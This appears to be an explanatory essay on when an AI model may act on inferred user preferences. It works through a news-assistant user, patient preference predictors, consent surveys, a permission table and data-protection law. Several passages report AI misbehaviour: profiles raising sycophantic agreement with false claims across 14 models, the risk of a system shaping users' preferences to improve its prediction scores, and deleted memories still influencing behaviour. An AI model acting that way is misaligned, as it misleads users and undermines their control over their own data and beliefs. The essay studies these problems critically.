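| Weekday choices | Summary in 18 of 20 pairs |
| Weekend choices | Long report in 7 of 10 pairs |
| True of her? | Yes, according to Maya |
| Wanted on weekdays? | Not yet asked |
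| Status | Unresolved |
| What would settle it | New weekend pairs, and her answer about weekdays |

Parts of this format already exist. In *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026), each claim consists of a direction ("prefer" or "avoid"), a subject and the numbers of the supporting records. Sun and colleagues recommend marking whether the user stated a claim, a model inferred it from linked evidence, or a model produced it with no evidence. The voice assistant in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) stores stated preferences and inferred attributes separately, so that an inferred attribute can't replace a stated preference unnoticed.

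Rejected claims need an entry too. If the tester deleted the sentence about political scandals, the model would probably write it again after Maya's next month of clicks. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that cannot automatically restore a preference once the user has rejected it. Maya's entry would record that the sentence predicted her choices, that she didn't want it applied, and when she said so.

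The assistant can help settle the conflict, though which entry it should follow in the meantime is a separate question. One response that Yang and colleagues recommend is a reversible trial. For two weeks, the assistant could put the long report first on weekday mornings, with the summary one tap away, and then ask Maya whether she wants to keep it that way.

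## What each test permits a system to do

Until Maya says what she wants on weekdays, the assistant has to decide what to put at the top of her screen at 7:40 on Monday morning. Her choices support showing the summary. She also accepted the sentence about long reports, but that supports showing the report only if she meant it as an instruction.

The assistant's developers need to separate evidence of what Maya will probably choose from permission to act on it. A prediction score is only evidence. If a profile has predicted Maya's subscription renewals with 95% accuracy, there is good reason to believe she will renew the next one, but she hasn't agreed to pay for it. Endorsement is also evidence, within the limits of what people know about themselves, and it can give permission, but only for the use that the person understood.

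Medical ethics has a similar distinction for advance directives, in which people give instructions for their treatment in case they later become unable to decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called such directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A directive helps doctors work out what the patient would choose, but writing it is also a decision, much like signing a contract.

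### Choices, reflection and inconsistent preferences

The case for relying on choices comes from welfare economics, which has traditionally treated people as better off when they get what they prefer. Thoma (2020) notes that part of the appeal is humility about other people's interests. An assistant that follows Maya's clicks doesn't have to decide whether investigations are better for her than summaries. Clicks also take some of her time, whereas she can say that she likes long reports without reading any.

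Different kinds of behaviour can point to different preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four AI models side by side. They recorded ratings, rankings and how much people said they would pay for each model, along with behaviour such as which model a person spoke to first and how much they typed. Ratings and stated willingness to pay identified the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Explicit judgements and behaviour agreed only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among the four models. A developer who wants to infer preferences from behaviour must first decide which behaviour to use as evidence.

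Another view holds that people's considered judgements take priority over their habits. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. His example was a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Taking the drug shows the craving but not the wish to resist it. On this view, when Maya says she doesn't want scandal stories chosen for her, she is judging her own clicks, so further clicks don't override what she says.

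The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. People can form such a desire carelessly or to impress somebody. A reasonable reply is that its authority depends on how the person formed it. A person endorses a claim reflectively when they understand the claim and how it will be used, and continue to endorse it afterward. That endorsement deserves much more authority than a quick "yes" on a settings page.

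A more radical objection is that there may be no true preference to find. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person. In one experiment they use as an example, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Nothing about the mug justifies the difference, but that doesn't establish which price is the mistake.

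In another of their examples, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. If Maya chooses long reports on Sunday but summaries on Monday's train, treating the Sunday choice as her real preference likewise needs an argument.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Their critics think purification works more widely. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions each of the three charges he identifies in Infante and colleagues' case: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. *The Econ within or the Econ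 above* defends purification through structural rationality, roughly the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. This idea requires no inner agent.

Even if that defence succeeds, consistency may not determine what to show Maya, because she could become consistent by always choosing summaries or by always choosing long reports. The objection is therefore a serious problem for a developer who claims to have discovered what she truly wants. It is less of a problem for permission, because people can decide without already having a settled preference. If Maya says "give me summaries on weekdays", the assistant may do so. Her answer might still depend on when and how the assistant asked, which is a reason to ask more than once and make it easy for her to change her mind.

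### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot answer

Some patients cannot be asked again. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

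When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Surrogates need that help because they get about a third of cases wrong in hypothetical tests, according to a review that Funer and Hempeler cite.

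In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of demographically similar people. Earp and colleagues instead propose fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that a similar prototype has reached up to 70.6% accuracy, which its developers say is at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Two of those developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal.

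Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction deserves less weight than a wish the patient expressed, because a prediction is indirect evidence and the patient didn't make it. They therefore want developers to put more effort into tools that help people discuss and record their wishes while they can. Earp and colleagues agree that expressed wishes come first, and they intend their predictor for patients who left no applicable wishes.

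How much a prediction supports autonomy also depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which surveyed German doctors, contrasts two conceptions. Neither a predictor nor a relative can restore autonomy if it means making one's own decisions, but a more accurate predictor can help if it means receiving care that fits one's preferences.

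Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. Someone might accept a prediction based on past treatment decisions but object to one based on social media posts. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance which sources a predictor may use and letting them refuse its use altogether. This answers the objection only for people who were asked in time.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma. If patients' records contain statements that bear on the decision, relatives should read those statements. If the records contain no such statements, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while appearing to know the patient. Marchegiani proposes that AI instead retrieve the patient's own words, with their date and context. This guards well against invented wishes, but the dilemma overlooks weak pieces of evidence that become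 stronger when combined. A hundred small decisions about risk might be informative even if none of them mentions tube feeding.

Sharadin warns in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can also improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. That seems unlikely with an unconscious patient, but it is a realistic risk with a news assistant that influences what Maya reads every day and then counts her reading as evidence of her preferences. Sharadin considers the harm relatively minor for short videos and serious for medical care.

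The most promising suggestion is for a predictor to fill in a draft directive while the person can still approve or edit it. The prediction would save effort, and the person's approval would give the document its authority. For a patient who never had that chance, Rid and Wendler describe three roles for a predictor: informing the discussion, setting a default that a surrogate can reject, or setting a default that applies unless there is a compelling reason against it. These roles differ in how much authority the surrogate keeps, so a higher accuracy score can't determine which one is appropriate.

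The best argument for acting only on a prediction of a patient's preferences is that nobody can ask the patient. This argument rarely applies to an assistant, because it can usually ask its user.

### What people accept

People may accept a harmful use or object to a harmless one, so surveys can't determine what a system should do. But they show where developers are likely to assume permission that people haven't given.

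Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM-X participants to rate six ways of personalising AI for usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy. Active methods, which rely on what people deliberately tell the system, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for passive methods, which infer preferences without asking. Participants were most willing to let a system use their stated preferences and their ratings of its replies, and least willing to let it use physiological responses or psychological characteristics. Chat history ranked between these because participants thought it useful but felt it gave them less control. Maya's profile began as a passive inference from her chats. Reviewing it makes the method more active, but Kirk and colleagues did not ask whether a review would change participants' minds.

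The 18-person study by Monteiro and colleagues also examined which qualities of an inference were associated with comfort about its use. The researchers analysed all the ratings together, so each result below is adjusted for the other qualities.

| Quality of the inference | Use by the AI platform | Use by advertisers | Use by tools that take actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
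| Useful for the system to know | More comfort | No clear link | More comfort |
| Intrusive | Less comfort | Less comfort | Less comfort |
| Surprising | No clear link | Less comfort | Less comfort |

When the recipient was the AI platform, each extra point of usefulness on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of a higher comfort rating by about 2.4. Accuracy had no detectable effect of its own for any recipient, though it may matter indirectly, since participants tended to find accurate inferences more useful. Even so, a developer can't assume that people will welcome a use of an inference just because the inference is accurate.

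Surprise made intrusive inferences harder to accept. Participants' average comfort with the system having made an inference at all was 1.74 out of 5 if the inference was intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 if it was intrusive but expected. Only 35 inferences fell into these two groups, and most participants used AI every day, so the result is tentative. It suggests that developers should tell people what kinds of claims a system will infer before showing them the claims.

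Attitudes can also change once people start using a system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Several changes in how they related to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Permission that Maya gives on her first day may therefore need renewing, partly because using the assistant may have changed what she is willing to share.

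### A matched profile can increase flattery

Suppose Maya types, "The council obviously took bribes over the housing contracts, didn't it?" The documents show that the council overpaid but contain no evidence of bribery, and a good assistant would tell her so.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a profile makes an assistant less likely to correct the user. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that was wrong, disputed or impossible to verify. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A reply counted as inappropriate agreement if the model did not challenge a claim that it should have challenged.

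Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The increase was about the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. A profile of a different invented user made little difference.

In a prediction test, a large gap between results with the true profile and results with a stranger's is a sign of success. In this experiment, the gap shows that a model used accurate information about someone to agree with them when it shouldn't have. The effect was smaller when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. The experiment was a stress test with invented users, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

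Neither test would reliably catch flattery, because people often like agreement. In PRISM-X, models fine-tuned on people's preferences became more sycophantic. People rated replies about 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale, after accounting for length and other traits. A profile that led to flattering replies could therefore predict a user's ratings well, and the user might sincerely approve of the replies.

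Her profile can reasonably influence which stories the assistant offers, how long its answers are and how bluntly it corrects her, but it has no bearing on whether the council took bribes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers may need to leave profiles out of the prompt, or summarise them differently, when a task calls for factual correction.

### Six uses, from a news list to an override

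Before deciding whether to ask Maya, a developer can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of the question. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, *L* the loss to her if it is wrong, and *k* the cost to her of answering. If costs were all that mattered, acting without asking would make sense only when:

> (1 − p) × L < k

Suppose the assistant puts the right story first 70% of the time. When it is wrong, Maya spends three seconds scrolling, but answering a question takes her ten seconds. Guessing wastes 0.9 seconds on average, so asking every time would waste more time than it saves. Now suppose the assistant is considering buying her a non-refundable £60 subscription. If its predictions are 95% accurate, buying without asking has an expected loss of £3. If Maya's time is worth £20 an hour, ten seconds are worth about 6p, so the prediction would have to be right more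 than 99.9% of the time to justify not asking.

The formula leaves out permission. Maya might happily have bought the subscription, but she didn't agree to it. The table adds permission to the requirements for six uses, ordered roughly by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. These requirements are proposals, not an established standard.

| Use | What the assistant needs | What should end the permission |
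|---|---|---|
| Ordering a list | A profile that beats the baseline and a stranger's profile, and no objection from Maya | She objects, or the profile stops beating the baseline |
| Setting a reversible default | Good predictions in that setting, and her agreement to the default | She keeps switching away, or the agreed period ends |
| Drafting in her name | Claims she has endorsed, and her review of each draft | She withdraws a claim or stops wanting drafts |
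| Spending money or making commitments | Her approval of the purchase, or of a clear limit | The price or terms change, the limit runs out, or she withdraws |
| Speaking for her to others | Her approval of the content and the audience | She corrects it, or the audience or subject changes |
| Overriding a present request | An earlier instruction from her that covers this exact case | She cancels it in the way she agreed beforehand |

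The assistant can order a list on prediction alone because every story stays available and it has to use some order. Infante and colleagues discuss a similar example, a cafeteria where diners tend to take whatever is displayed prominently, so any arrangement affects what they eat. On Monday morning, the assistant can put the summary first, since Maya picked it in 18 of 20 weekday pairs, and keep the long report visible below it. It can also ask her the unanswered question about weekdays. Her objection to scandal stories still counts, however well the profile's sentence about them predicts her clicks.

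Opening the summary automatically would make it a default, which needs more safeguards because people often leave defaults alone. If Maya reads whatever opens, her reading no longer shows what she would have picked. The assistant could offer her an open choice on one morning in five and test the profile only on those mornings. The default should also have an end date because preferences can change. Even for end-of-life care, roughly 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

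A draft letter to the council carries more risk because it speaks for Maya, but it has no effect until she sends it. Her review authorizes only that letter. A prediction test can show whether she changes drafts less when the assistant uses her own profile than when it uses a stranger's. Since people may too easily accept a fluent account of their own views, the assistant should highlight any belief or personal detail she hasn't already endorsed.

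Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to approve each action a tool took for them, although the researchers warn that constant requests could become a burden. A tired user may start approving requests without reading them. For spending, Maya could instead give permission within a limit, such as renewing one magazine at up to £6 a month until June. If the price rises to £7, the assistant has to ask again, even if her profile predicts she would pay.

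Speaking for Maya is riskier still, because other people may act on what they hear before she can correct it. Suppose her residents' association asks the assistant what she thinks of the housing contracts. If she has agreed to share her views with the association, the assistant can use Marchegiani's idea and pass on something she said, with the date. It shouldn't compose a new opinion in her voice. If she later corrects the message, the assistant should send the correction to everyone who received the original.

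A system needs the most specific permission to override a request. Maya asked the assistant not to choose scandal stories for her, but she didn't ask it to refuse them, so it should provide one if she requests it at eleven at night. Funer and Hempeler's ranking likewise puts a capable patient's present decision above anything the patient wrote earlier.

Maya might, however, have told the assistant to make her wait ten minutes whenever she asks for scandal stories late at night. Frankfurt's view supports following that instruction, because it expresses which desires she wants to act on. The objection from Infante and colleagues supports keeping the delay mild, because the preferences she had when she wrote the instruction are not obviously more truly hers than the ones she has at eleven at night. A short delay that she can cancel the next morning is consistent with both arguments. Without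 her instruction, a prediction that she will regret reading the story would not be enough to justify the delay.

### Data-protection law and product controls

Maya can withdraw permission only if she can find a claim and make the system stop using it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some of the rights they need to do this. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can ask to see their data and have errors corrected, and they can ask an organisation to restrict its use of a disputed item while it checks the item's accuracy.

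The regulation covers opinions as well as facts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a model's inference that Maya enjoys football would be her personal data. The court also held that the accuracy of personal data depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected it. The regulation sets no minimum prediction score or acceptance rate, so passing either test isn't enough to comply.

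Maya can use the right to correction against the football sentence, because it is false. The right is less useful against the sentence about political scandals, which is true but unwanted. To challenge that one, she would have to withdraw her consent, if the company relies on consent, or object to the profiling. If she objects, the company may be able to continue on compelling grounds, depending on its legal basis, but it must always stop using her data for direct marketing.

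Assistants including ChatGPT and Claude let users read and delete stored memories, according to Monteiro and colleagues, who consulted company pages in April 2026. Users can also enter information about themselves in ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" (Akbulut and colleagues). But Monteiro and colleagues describe a single, general opt-out as the usual pattern in consumer products. They recommend separate controls for rejecting a new inference, correcting it, limiting its use and letting it expire, with approval for each recipient and purpose.

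Deleting a visible sentence may not remove the preference it describes, because ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details that the model still uses. Maya's tester can check by deleting the sentence about political scandals and asking the assistant to rank new stories. If the assistant still ranks scandals higher for Maya than for someone with no history, the system has kept the preference somewhere she can't see.
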